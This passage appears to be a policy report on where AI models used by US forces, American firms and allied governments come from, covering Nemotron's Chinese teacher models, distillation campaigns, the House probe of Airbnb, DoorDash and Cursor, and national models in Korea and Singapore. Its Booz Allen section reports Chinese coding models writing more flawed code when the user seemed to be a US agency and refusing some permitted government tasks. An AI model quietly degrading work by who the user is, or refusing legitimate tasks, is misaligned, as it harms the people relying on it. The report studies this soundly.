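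Super's Chinese teacher models come from the same four families that a PLA unit requested in the May notice, and American agencies accuse all four developers of distilling American models. NVIDIA used one of these models, MiniMax's M2.5, to teach Super how to program as an agent. MiniMax released M2.5 in February 2026, and that same month Anthropic described a MiniMax distillation campaign that ended with the launch of a new model. If M2.5 was that model and Anthropic's account is right, Super may have learned indirectly from Claude. The department could then ban Claude and still install a model that had acquired some of Claude's behavior.

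### Which Nemotron do American forces run?

No public source shows which Nemotron model runs on American military networks, or whether any does. The 1 May agreement shows only that NVIDIA and the department had a deal or were close to one.

*Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in late June Palantir launched a product for adapting and running Nemotron models in classified environments. The launch shows that the product is on offer to US agencies, not that the military has used it. The product also collects usage data for further training, so an agency's copy of a model could soon differ from the one NVIDIA documented.

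The teachers listed for Nemotron 3 may not be the ones used for the version a military customer chooses. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (1 December 2026) describes tests on several Nemotron 3.5 models. Two of them, Lightning and Super VL, are the same size as Nano and Super. NVIDIA may have built them from the same base models, but matching sizes don't prove it. NVIDIA has also announced Nemotron 4 Super, with a new architecture, for early 2027.

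### Reflection and models for troops in the field

Reflection is the least documented of the model suppliers in the May agreements. Breaking Defense describes it only as a newer start-up backed by NVIDIA. Michael probably had Reflection and NVIDIA in mind when he spoke of open-source suppliers, but the agreement doesn't name a Reflection model or the text and teacher models used to train it. Reflection would have the same reasons as NVIDIA to use Chinese teacher models, which are capable and free to run, but that is a guess. NVIDIA's investment in the company is not evidence that the two share training data.

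The developers of the older Llama-based projects, including Defense Llama, named Meta's models as the base. Scale AI is vaguer about its newest military project. In its December post, the company says it worked with a Department of War customer to fine-tune "a small open-source model" for writing intelligence reports. It claims that the model does this better than systems built on leading models, at less than 1% of the cost, and that it runs on portable devices when officers have no connection. The post includes no scores.

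Scale AI doesn't name the base model either. Nemotron is the natural guess, because the rest of the post is about NVIDIA's models and Scale AI sells a service for customising them. A small Llama, GPT-OSS or Qwen model would also fit the description, although Qwen is Chinese and would be politically awkward for a Pentagon contractor.

### What can be said about Chinese ancestry

No public document shows an American military system running weights that a Chinese company trained. There is firm evidence that Nemotron 3 was trained on outputs from Chinese models, but not that the military uses it. If the Pentagon runs the Nano or Super version, it is using a model trained on outputs from Qwen and DeepSeek, even though it bans DeepSeek's own models from defence systems.

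The public record doesn't show whether Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok were trained on synthetic data from Chinese models. Nemotron may appear to rely more on Chinese models than its rivals do partly because NVIDIA disclosed which models generated its synthetic data. The other companies' silence doesn't prove that they used no Chinese models, or that they all did. A military buyer could settle much of this by requiring suppliers to list the models that generated their synthetic data, as NVIDIA does voluntarily.

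## Chinese open-weight models inside American commercial software

NVIDIA chose to name the Chinese models it used for Nemotron, but Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, was slower to disclose its use of one. In March 2026 Anysphere released Composer 2, a coding model that it described as equal to leading American models but cheaper. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* reports that the company later disclosed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi. The chairmen of two House committees, quoted in ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*, said the version was Kimi K2.5.

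Composer 2 is more closely related to a Chinese model than Nemotron is, because Anysphere started from Moonshot's weights while NVIDIA pretrained its own. DeepSeek similarly built on an American model when it trained Meta's Llama further, but it kept "Llama" in the new model's name, whereas the name "Composer 2" doesn't refer to Moonshot. The committees found that the connection became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, a business could have used Composer 2 without knowing that a Chinese company had trained its base model.

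### The House investigation

The two chairmen, Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened their investigation on 29 April 2026 with letters to Anysphere and the rental company Airbnb. They added the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies and academics. They published a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November.

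The chairmen call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Each company's use of a Chinese model was already public when the chairmen wrote to it. The investigation is therefore good evidence of how companies use these models but can't show how many do.

The chairmen reached five findings. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track. Businesses choose these models for their low cost, flexibility and near-leading performance, which no American open-weight model matches at the same price. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, and American firms also sell training data to Chinese laboratories. The committees believe Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent on its technology. They also think the risks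 are growing as the models improve, partly because ordinary tests may miss differences in how the models behave.

The evidence for these findings varies in quality. The chairmen cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories, but they present the figure as unconfirmed. They base their account of Beijing's intentions on an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and on state researchers who wrote about creating lasting dependence. These sources show that the government wants the models to spread, but Alibaba and Moonshot also have commercial reasons to give models away.

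According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees report that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading open-model site, almost certainly Hugging Face. Download share is a poor measure of use. An automated test that downloads the same files every night can add to the count each time, while a company can download a model once and run it on millions of customer messages. The figure also includes downloads from all over the world, so it isn't a share of American use.

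### Airbnb and DoorDash

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. The chairmen gave this remark as their main reason for investigating Airbnb, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

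DoorDash has tried more Chinese models. It told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It also said it had approved and deployed 25 model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. DoorDash probably counts successive versions of a model as separate families, because six developers would not normally have 25 between them. The $5,000 threshold is low for a company of its size, so some of the 25 may be small projects.

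The best-documented example is DoorDash's internal system for reviewing code. Co-founder Andy Fang said publicly that the company sent difficult tasks to an American model and simpler ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to a letter to DoorDash from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee. DoorDash reported that this combination beat an earlier one based on two Claude models and cost less. The comparison used DoorDash's own benchmark, and the committees asked to see how the benchmark worked. The American model was probably Claude Fable 5, which DoorDash's researchers praised alongside Kimi in a post described by Quartz (2026). If so, DoorDash has paired a Moonshot model with one from Anthropic, which accuses Moonshot of copying its models.

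Airbnb and DoorDash both said that they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none. Contracts and spending records therefore reveal little about how far Chinese models have spread, and would not show either company's connection to Chinese AI. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

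The companies have said little else in public. DoorDash told Quartz in July that it looked forward to discussing the safe use of "American-developed frontier models and open-weight models", without mentioning China. None of the three immediately responded to Smalley (2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*) when the committees published their findings. In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the chairmen do not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. A CNBC report reproduced on Slashdot noted in July that private companies were free to use Chinese models.

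### How a Chinese base could reach a defence contractor

The chairmen warn that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The first few of these steps have already happened with Composer 2. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, Anysphere trained it further and renamed it, and customers used the result through Cursor. If an engineer at a defence contractor then used Composer 2, the Chinese base model would be three steps from the armed forces, with Anysphere and the contractor in between.

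The armed forces would probably receive code written with the model rather than the model itself. Anysphere keeps Composer 2 proprietary, so a contractor can't simply download the weights and install them on an isolated network. But an engineer could write code with Composer 2 on an office computer, and the contractor could later install that code in a military system. The overlap would then be in the model's outputs, and an inspection of the finished system would find no Chinese weights.

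Chinese weights could also reach contractors through a supplier, which might fine-tune Qwen, much as Airbnb did, to summarise documents and sell the result as an offline product under its own brand. The contractor would then have Alibaba's weights on its network and might not know it. Suppliers can say very little in public about the models they use. Scale AI, for example, describes its new military model only as "a small open-source model", although nothing indicates that the model is Chinese.

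The public accounts of the House investigation document no instance of either route. Its three case studies concern consumer services and commercial software, and none of IANS, Bot Mutiny or Smalley mentions a defence contractor that received a Chinese model under another name. The closest connection is through ownership. CNBC reported in July that SpaceX, one of the eight companies that agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, would buy Cursor for $60 billion. The purchase would put Composer 2, which is built on Kimi, under the same owner as the Pentagon's Grok, but it would not make the two models related. No public source shows that SpaceX uses Composer 2 in defence work.

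### Booz Allen's test of Chinese coding models

If contractors did use these models, the quality of the code would matter more than the developer's name. Booz Allen, an American consultancy that works for defence and intelligence agencies, tested four Chinese models and one American model in May 2026. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) describes more than 2,800 trials, in which the models wrote, checked or modified software and produced about 460,000 lines of code.

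The testers varied who the user appeared to be, with prompts describing, for example, a US defence contractor or Chinese or Russian users. The tasks involved subjects such as the US Navy and Taiwan's air defences, and in some, the models had to find ten security flaws that the testers had planted. The testers also compared English prompts with Mandarin ones, and models accessed over the internet with models run on local machines. The published results cover only the English prompts.

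In one pair of sample prompts, the first asks for an internal administration console and the second asks for the same console for a US government agency. Booz Allen scored the security flaws in the code and measured how much the score changed when the prompt mentioned the government:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
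| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

Qwen's 130% increase means its score was 2.3 times as high for a government user as for a neutral one. Each percentage is relative to that model's own score for a neutral user, so the percentages don't show which model wrote the safest code. Booz Allen found no deliberate backdoors and acknowledges that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally.

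Qwen's result is large enough to justify more tests, but DeepSeek's 5% could easily be chance. Booz Allen doesn't explain how it calculated the score, how many trials each percentage is based on or how large the margin of error is. If it divided the trials equally, each model had about 560. That would be about five for each combination of the three kinds of task, three subjects, three personas, two languages and two ways of running the model. The comparison of government and neutral users presumably pools many of these combinations, but not the Mandarin ones.

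Qwen's result may also have a less sinister explanation: a request from a government agency might lead a model to write a longer and more elaborate program, with more places for mistakes. It is unclear whether the scores adjust for the amount of code. American models might react the same way, but the comparison included only one, Claude Opus 4.6, which is too few to tell. Claude Opus 4.6 is also an expensive closed model, and a comparison with an American open-weight model such as GPT-OSS or Nemotron would have been more useful to a company choosing what to download.

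Kimi's result is the most relevant to Composer 2, because Booz Allen tested the version that Anysphere used as its base. Booz Allen reported that Kimi showed no increase in flaws for government users and performed best overall. Anysphere's further training could have changed this behaviour, so Composer 2 would need its own test.

The effect on refusals was clearer. All four Chinese models refused some mock US government tasks that Beijing would oppose, such as building a platform for Chinese dissidents to report wrongdoing. MiniMax consistently refused to check the code of an American weapons system for security flaws. A contractor would notice a refusal, unlike a hidden flaw, and could switch to another model.

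Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the conclusions. It recommends banning government and critical infrastructure from using the Chinese models it tested. It also calls for more evaluation of foreign models, which it says it has built the expertise and tools to do. But it also published Kimi's result, which weakens its case for treating all Chinese models alike.

### What the September advisory adds

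The Chinese models inside American products may have been trained on the outputs of American ones. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) gives the most detailed official account of this. The advisory was written to help American developers stop distillation, not to warn companies like Airbnb about using Chinese models. But it covers the makers of Qwen and Kimi, so it is relevant to the ancestry of Airbnb's assistant and Composer 2.

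The agencies say the companies hid their requests by sending some through cloud providers and resellers that obscured who was asking, and others through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The companies also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one path, the agencies say, software automatically switched to another.

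The agencies list the American models whose data they say DeepSeek and Moonshot used for training. They report that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o, and Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot developed K2.5 from K2, so Composer 2 may have inherited something from GPT-4o through Moonshot's models. The sections on the two companies include no account records or token counts, so it is hard to judge how much their models learned from the American ones.

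The lists also seem imprecise about which American models were used to train which Chinese ones, though this doesn't refute the main accusation. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of the twelve, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the period they give. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights Moonshot could have downloaded without any proxies.

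The agencies recommend that American developers detect suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers. If Moonshot trained a future Kimi on altered answers and an American company built a coding tool on that model, the tool might inherit the errors. The developer that altered the answers would have no way of knowing which American products the errors had reached.

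### Disclosure, limits and the case for Chinese models

The chairmen make twelve recommendations. They want a national effort to build American open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and their origins. They would also ban Chinese models from high-risk tasks in critical infrastructure and, apart from narrow waivers, from the government's own systems and its contractors' work. (The Pentagon already has some bans of its own.)

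The proposed ban depends on the bill of materials, because a contractor can't remove a Chinese model that it doesn't know it has. For Composer 2, a single line naming Kimi K2.5 would have been enough to disclose it. But a list of the models inside a finished product would omit a model used only to write the product's code. To cover such models, suppliers would also have to list the tools their programmers used.

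A detailed record might contain the information the committees requested in their letter to DoorDash: the developer and version of each Chinese model, any modifications, where the company had obtained the files and a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes the hash. It can confirm that DoorDash has an exact copy of what Moonshot published, but not that a fine-tuned model descends from Kimi, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The record would therefore still depend on suppliers being honest.

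The chairmen justify limits on the models by comparing them with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash's experience only partly supports the comparison. It estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately. Changing a model is usually much easier than replacing the radios on thousands of towers, if the company knows which model it is running.

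The word "dependence" also overstates the risk of suddenly losing access. The chairmen note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Neither would stop Airbnb from running the weights it already has, although it might not get later versions.

The chairmen also raise a risk that a ban on Chinese models in federal work would do little to reduce. They report that retraining Zhipu's newest open-weight model could cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, and that the model can build complete cyber exploits without help. Criminals can download it whether or not American contractors may use it, and users can retrain American open-weight models in the same way.

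The practical case for Chinese models is strong, and the chairmen concede much of it in their letter to DoorDash. They accept that open weights can offer good performance at lower cost, more control over customisation and less reliance on a few closed suppliers. A company that holds the weights can keep customers' data on its own servers, test the model as often as it likes and prevent the developer from changing it unannounced. The Pentagon excluded Claude because it feared that Anthropic might alter the model, which is much less of a worry with weights already on the customer's machines. Inspecting the weights has limits, however, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers what a model has been trained to do. Testing could also miss a flaw that appears only after an unusual prompt.

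The committees report that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the most recent independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese models, although it is unclear whether that ranking included Meta's Muse Spark Open. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) also says that most capable open-weight models are Chinese and wants safer American ones to be a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. In August, Microsoft (2026) posted an industry letter supporting open-weight models. The letter argues that the US military already uses open-source software and that open AI models could likewise give Americans more control over their technology.

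There is wide agreement that the United States should build better open-weight models, but it is harder to decide what companies should do until then. Disclosure is easier to justify than a general ban, because it places little burden on companies and helps even buyers who go on to choose a Chinese model. For military work, a stricter rule is reasonable if a good enough American model is available to contractors, but Booz Allen's results for Qwen and Kimi suggest that contractors should also test each model rather than rely on its nationality.

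## What allied governments build their models on

US allies can choose between American and Chinese weights, much as Airbnb and DoorDash did, and some also have domestic companies that pretrain base models. Most state-backed national models come from science ministries and research councils, so they are poor evidence of what a country's armed forces run. The table therefore lists national models separately from military use. A dash marks a gap in the public documents, where a model or military use may still exist.

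| Government | Defence systems | State-backed national models | Likely origin of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral, under a framework agreement | – | Own base |
| United Kingdom | Google and Palantir platforms | – | American closed models |
| NATO | Google and Palantir platforms | – | American closed models |
| Japan | – | LLM-jp, ABEJA's model | Own base and Qwen |
| South Korea | – | LG, SK Telecom and Upstage models | Own base |
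| Taiwan | – | TAIDE | Llama and Gemma |
| Singapore | – | SEA-LION | American, Chinese and Swiss open weights |

### France, the United Kingdom and NATO

France's military has the clearest public record of relying on a home-grown model. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that pretrains its own base models. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (The Star, 2026) reports that the agreement covers the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement. According to Janes, the ministry set up AMIAD in May 2024 to guarantee sovereign control over AI.

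Mistral said in a statement quoted by Marchandon that it would install its products on France's own infrastructure. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* gives the framework agreement's term as three years. The agreement only sets the terms on which the ministry can order products, so it doesn't establish the deployment described in the headline. It also covers Mistral's models in general, so it doesn't show which one a given unit runs. Mistral discloses little about its training text, so French systems could have been trained on the outputs of American or Chinese models even though their weights are French.

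NATO has bought American platforms. Its communications agency acquired a version of Palantir's Maven for the alliance's military headquarters in March 2025, and that November it agreed to use an isolated Google cloud at a NATO training and analysis centre. The UK Ministry of Defence reached agreements with both companies in September 2025.

A platform can run several models, so these purchases don't identify a base model. The American version of Maven included Claude before the Pentagon's ban, but NATO's version may not have. Google can supply Gemini on isolated networks, so it is a plausible candidate for both Britain and NATO. Meta has also offered them Llama. Judging by the suppliers, the British and NATO systems most likely depend on closed American models.

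### Japan and Taiwan

Japan's economy ministry has supported both models trained from scratch and adaptations of Chinese models through its GENIAC programme. The National Institute of Informatics used this support to pretrain LLM-jp-3, a model with 172 billion parameters, which it released in December 2024. The Japanese company ABEJA used it to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B further on Japanese text. Neither release shows which models Japan's Self-Defense Forces use.

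Taiwan has adapted American model weights. Its National Science and Technology Council started the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, or TAIDE, in April 2023 to build a chatbot for traditional Chinese. The council trains it on Taiwanese text so that it gives correct information about Taiwan, according to OCAC News. AI Taiwan's *Taiwan-developed generative AI system to expand applications* reports that the first version was built on Llama 2. The developers later moved to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and TAIDE now also lists a version built on Google's Gemma 3.

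Taiwan's Llama 2-based model belongs to the same family as the models that two Chinese arms makers, AVIC and NORINCO, used in their experiments. But Meta pretrained each size of Llama 2 separately. Taiwan started from the 7-billion-weight model and NORINCO from the 70-billion-weight one, so their models share a developer and training text but no weights. It is unclear which size AVIC used.

OCAC News describes TAIDE applications in agriculture, healthcare and manufacturing, but no military ones. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) may now want a larger model. Chuang reports in *NSTC forms task force to lead Taiwan's multimodal AI foundation model development* that the NSTC has reversed earlier doubts about the TAIDE project.

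### South Korea's argument over "from scratch"

South Korea's science ministry runs a contest to develop national base models and gives entrants graphics processors, data and money for engineers. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026) reports that the ministry accepts only models designed and pretrained in South Korea, which rules out foreign models fine-tuned by Korean companies. But the July 2025 guidelines did not explicitly require teams to build every component from scratch.

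Five teams entered the first round: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. In early January 2026, two weeks or less before the ministry announced its decision, three of them were accused of using Chinese work.

The first accusation was against Upstage, a Seoul start-up. On 1 January Seok-hyun Ko, the head of another start-up, wrote on the developer site GitHub that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from Zhipu. If so, Upstage had entered a disguised Chinese model. The main technical evidence was a high cosine similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights. LayerNorm keeps the values passing through a network within a steady range, and its weights set how much to scale each value.

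Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Developers usually start LayerNorm weights at 1, and most stay positive during training, so unrelated models can score close to 1.

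For example, the lists (1.0, 1.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.8, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.97, even though the second list is lowest where the first is highest. Subtracting each list's average first lowers the similarity to −0.79. A high score on LayerNorm weights is therefore weak evidence of copying.

Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, replied on 2 January at a briefing for about 70 officials from industry and government, which some 2,000 people watched online. According to Digital Today, Kim called the similarity a statistical illusion. He also argued that the disputed weights, about 400,000 numbers, make up only 0.0004% of the model and that the rest is completely different. But the small size of the disputed part doesn't prove that the rest is different. The training logs and intermediate copies of the model that Kim disclosed are better evidence, because a model that started from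 Zhipu's weights would have performed well almost from the start of training.

Kim also compared the tokenisers, which split text into tokens. Upstage's has 196,000 entries and the other model's has about 150,000, with roughly 80,000 in common. That is 41% of Upstage's vocabulary, the figure Kim gave, and 53% of the other model's. Both are below the 70% that Kim considers normal for related tokenisers. But a developer can replace a tokeniser and keep most of a model's other weights, so this comparison alone could not settle the matter.

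Ko later apologised, Digital Today reports, and a researcher at the Korean technology company Kakao also rejected the claim of descent. The remaining complaint was that Upstage had reused inference code, the software that runs a finished model, without properly citing its licence. Upstage corrected the notice. SK Telecom faced a similar complaint about DeepSeek's code in its A.X K1 model. Inference code doesn't include a model's learned weights, so neither complaint was evidence that the Korean models used Chinese weights.

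Naver Cloud used Chinese weights in its HyperCLOVA X model, adding the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL 32B so that the model could process images. A vision encoder converts a picture into numbers that a language model can handle alongside text. Naver acknowledged using Alibaba's encoder, saying that it had comparable technology of its own but chose Alibaba's for compatibility and system optimisation.

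AJP reported a cosine similarity of 99.5% between the two encoders. This is much stronger evidence than the Upstage comparison, because most weights in an encoder are spread around zero, so unrelated encoders would normally score close to 0. An exact copy should score 100%, so Naver may have altered the encoder slightly, or the analyst may have compared the files imperfectly.

On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver and ranked LG first. Upstage and SK Telecom also advanced, but NC AI, which had faced no such accusation, was eliminated too. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026) translates the ministry's explanation. Naver's technical report had stated that its video and audio encoders used an existing open model's weights unchanged. The ministry objected to "free-riding on someone else's training experience". It considered the complaints about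 Upstage and SK Telecom a matter of ethical standards, not a technical reason to fail them.

The ministry stressed that Naver had kept the weights "frozen", which leaves it unclear whether further training would have made them acceptable. At the same briefing, it said that a team must initialise the weights and then train them itself. A fine-tuned Qwen encoder would fail that requirement and would still descend from Qwen. The ministry promised to score teams in future by how much of the training they had done themselves.

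The ministry then added a new entrant, Motif Technologies, and tightened the rules for the second round. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reports that the ministry raised the points for independence and usefulness from 10 to 15 out of 100 and had outside experts check whether entrants met a minimum standard of independence. On 18 August, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced again. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry cut Motif despite its strong results on global benchmarks.

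South Korea can therefore reasonably claim to have its own base models. But the requirements the ministry described cover a model's design and weights, not the source of its training text, so a team could apparently train on answers from Qwen or GPT and still pass. No military user appears in the accounts of the contest, so the winning models may be unrelated to those South Korean forces use.

### Why Singapore added Qwen

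Under South Korea's rules, almost every recent version of Singapore's national model would fail. AI Singapore, a state-funded research programme, develops SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages. It is part of a S$70 million national effort described in IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a page from Singapore's media and technology regulator. AI Singapore pretrained the small first-generation models itself and has adapted other developers' weights since then, as a version table from AI Singapore and its later releases show:

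| SEA-LION version | Starting weights | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Singapore |
| v2 | Llama 3 | United States |
| v3 | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | United States |
| v4 | Gemma, Qwen, Apertus | United States, China, Switzerland |
| v4.5 (27B model) | Qwen3.6 | China |
| v4.8 | Nemotron 3 | United States |

AI Singapore added a Chinese base model to its SEA-LION family without giving up American ones. The first large version built on Qwen appeared in October 2025, and press coverage the next month described this as a switch from an American model to a Chinese one, as in TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). But AI Singapore was already using Google's Gemma as well as Llama, and *SEA-LION v4* includes models built on Gemma, Qwen and Apertus.

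AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025) gives technical reasons for using Qwen3, citing its support for more than 100 languages and its reasoning ability. In Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025), AI Singapore's Leslie Teo said the partnership would help give the region AI that is "open, affordable, and locally relevant". A compressed version could run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which suits small companies without their own data centres. The model also ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's test for Southeast Asian languages.

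Another reason was Qwen's tokeniser. Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* reports that it handles scripts such as Thai and Burmese better. This advantage was not unique to Qwen, since AI Singapore had earlier praised Gemma's tokeniser on much the same grounds in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*.

Alibaba supplied the base model and technical support for the later training, while AI Singapore contributed regional data, optimisation and testing. That training used about 100 billion tokens, equal to roughly 0.3% of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba had pretrained Qwen3. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that the Gemma version received about 500 billion. Both amounts are large for an adaptation but small compared with the original pretraining.

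AI Singapore's head of partnerships, Mark Pereira, described a "multi-architectural strategy" to Thian in *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. AI Singapore did not publicly give a geopolitical reason for its choice of base models. Using several bases protects the programme if one developer stops publishing weights, as happened with Llama. That may be part of the appeal, though Pereira didn't say so.

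The next Qwen-based SEA-LION model drew more on the work of Alibaba, a Chinese company. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, updated in May 2026, starts from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and was trained on the outputs of a much larger Qwen3.5 model, also from Alibaba. Because Alibaba publishes the weights of both models, AI Singapore could use the larger model's token probabilities as well as its finished answers.

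### The move to Nemotron

By September 2026 AI Singapore had also adapted NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and Super. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes further pretraining on 150 billion tokens for Nano and 33.5 billion for Super. Nano's further pretraining took less than five days on 32 graphics processors. AI Singapore then trained both models on feedback from a third NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3 Ultra.

In this method, the student writes an answer and the teacher assesses each token of it. Training reduces a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

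D = Σᵥ S(v) log(S(v) / T(v))

S(v) and T(v) are again the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token v. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, D is 0.52, and Sydney contributes most of the penalty because the student gives it 40% and the teacher only 7%. The method corrects mistakes the student tends to make by moving its probabilities towards the teacher's.

The larger model's SEA-HELM score rose from 49.30 to 63.44, including increases from 4.98 to 31.35 in Burmese and from 21.83 to 56.35 in Tamil. These gains came despite NVIDIA's tokeniser, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser. AI Singapore accepted this drawback, although it had previously treated it as a reason to choose other bases.

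After this training, AI Singapore merged the smaller model with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, combining their weights into one model. Merging usually works only when the models share a base, so the successful merge is good evidence that Lightning descends from the same base as Nano. The matching sizes of Lightning and Nano were not enough to establish this.

### Sharing an ancestor with both Washington and Beijing

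Singapore's national programme now includes models related to both American and Chinese ones. SEA-LION v4.8 shares weights with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. If an American unit runs the Nano or Super version under NVIDIA's agreement with the Pentagon, its model and Singapore's have the same parent.

Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 is built on Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The PLA laboratory that asked for restricted chips in May 2025 named "Qwen-32B" as one of its models. Alibaba had released Qwen3-32B a few weeks earlier, so the laboratory may have meant the same model that AI Singapore later adapted, or it may have meant one of several older Qwen models of that size.

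An ally that used only v4.8, perhaps to avoid Chinese weights, would still have a model with some Chinese ancestry. AI Singapore built v4.8 on NVIDIA's Nemotron weights, which were trained partly on text written by Qwen, a Chinese model.

These links are between model families rather than armed forces, and neither the American nor the PLA connection shows a system in service. AI Singapore's descriptions of SEA-LION mention no military user. The closest link to security work in IMDA's account concerns MERaLiON, a separate national speech model. The consortium exploring its uses includes ST Engineering, a defence contractor, and HTX, the technology agency for Singapore's police and other home-affairs services. The listed uses include customer support and emotion detection, but not military operations.

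## Web text that American and Chinese models both learned from

American and Chinese developers both draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected since 2007. Two developers who start from this raw material can end up with very different text.

### From a crawl to a corpus

Common Crawl's software follows links across the web and saves the pages it finds. The organisation publishes them as snapshots several times a year. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Hugging Face, a model-sharing company, turned 96 of these snapshots into FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens.

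A saved page mixes its text with menus, advertising and layout code, so the first step is to extract the text. Common Crawl provides extracted text, but the team found that it kept too many menus, and a model trained on the team's own extraction performed better. The team then removed adult sites, used a small classifier to keep pages that were probably in English, and dropped highly repetitive pages. About 36 trillion tokens remained.

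The web is full of copies and near-copies. To find them, the team split each page into overlapping five-word sequences. The similarity of two pages, s, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either page. Comparing every pair of pages directly would take far too long, so the team used MinHash, a method that reduces each page to 112 numbers. Two pages match on any one of these numbers with probability s. The team sorted the numbers into 14 groups of eight and counted two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. The chance of this is

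P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two pages that are 50% similar count as duplicates about 5% of the time, two that are 75% similar about 77% of the time, and two that are 90% similar almost always. Removing duplicates within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens. Further rules, such as those against placeholder text and cookie notices, cut the total to 15 trillion.

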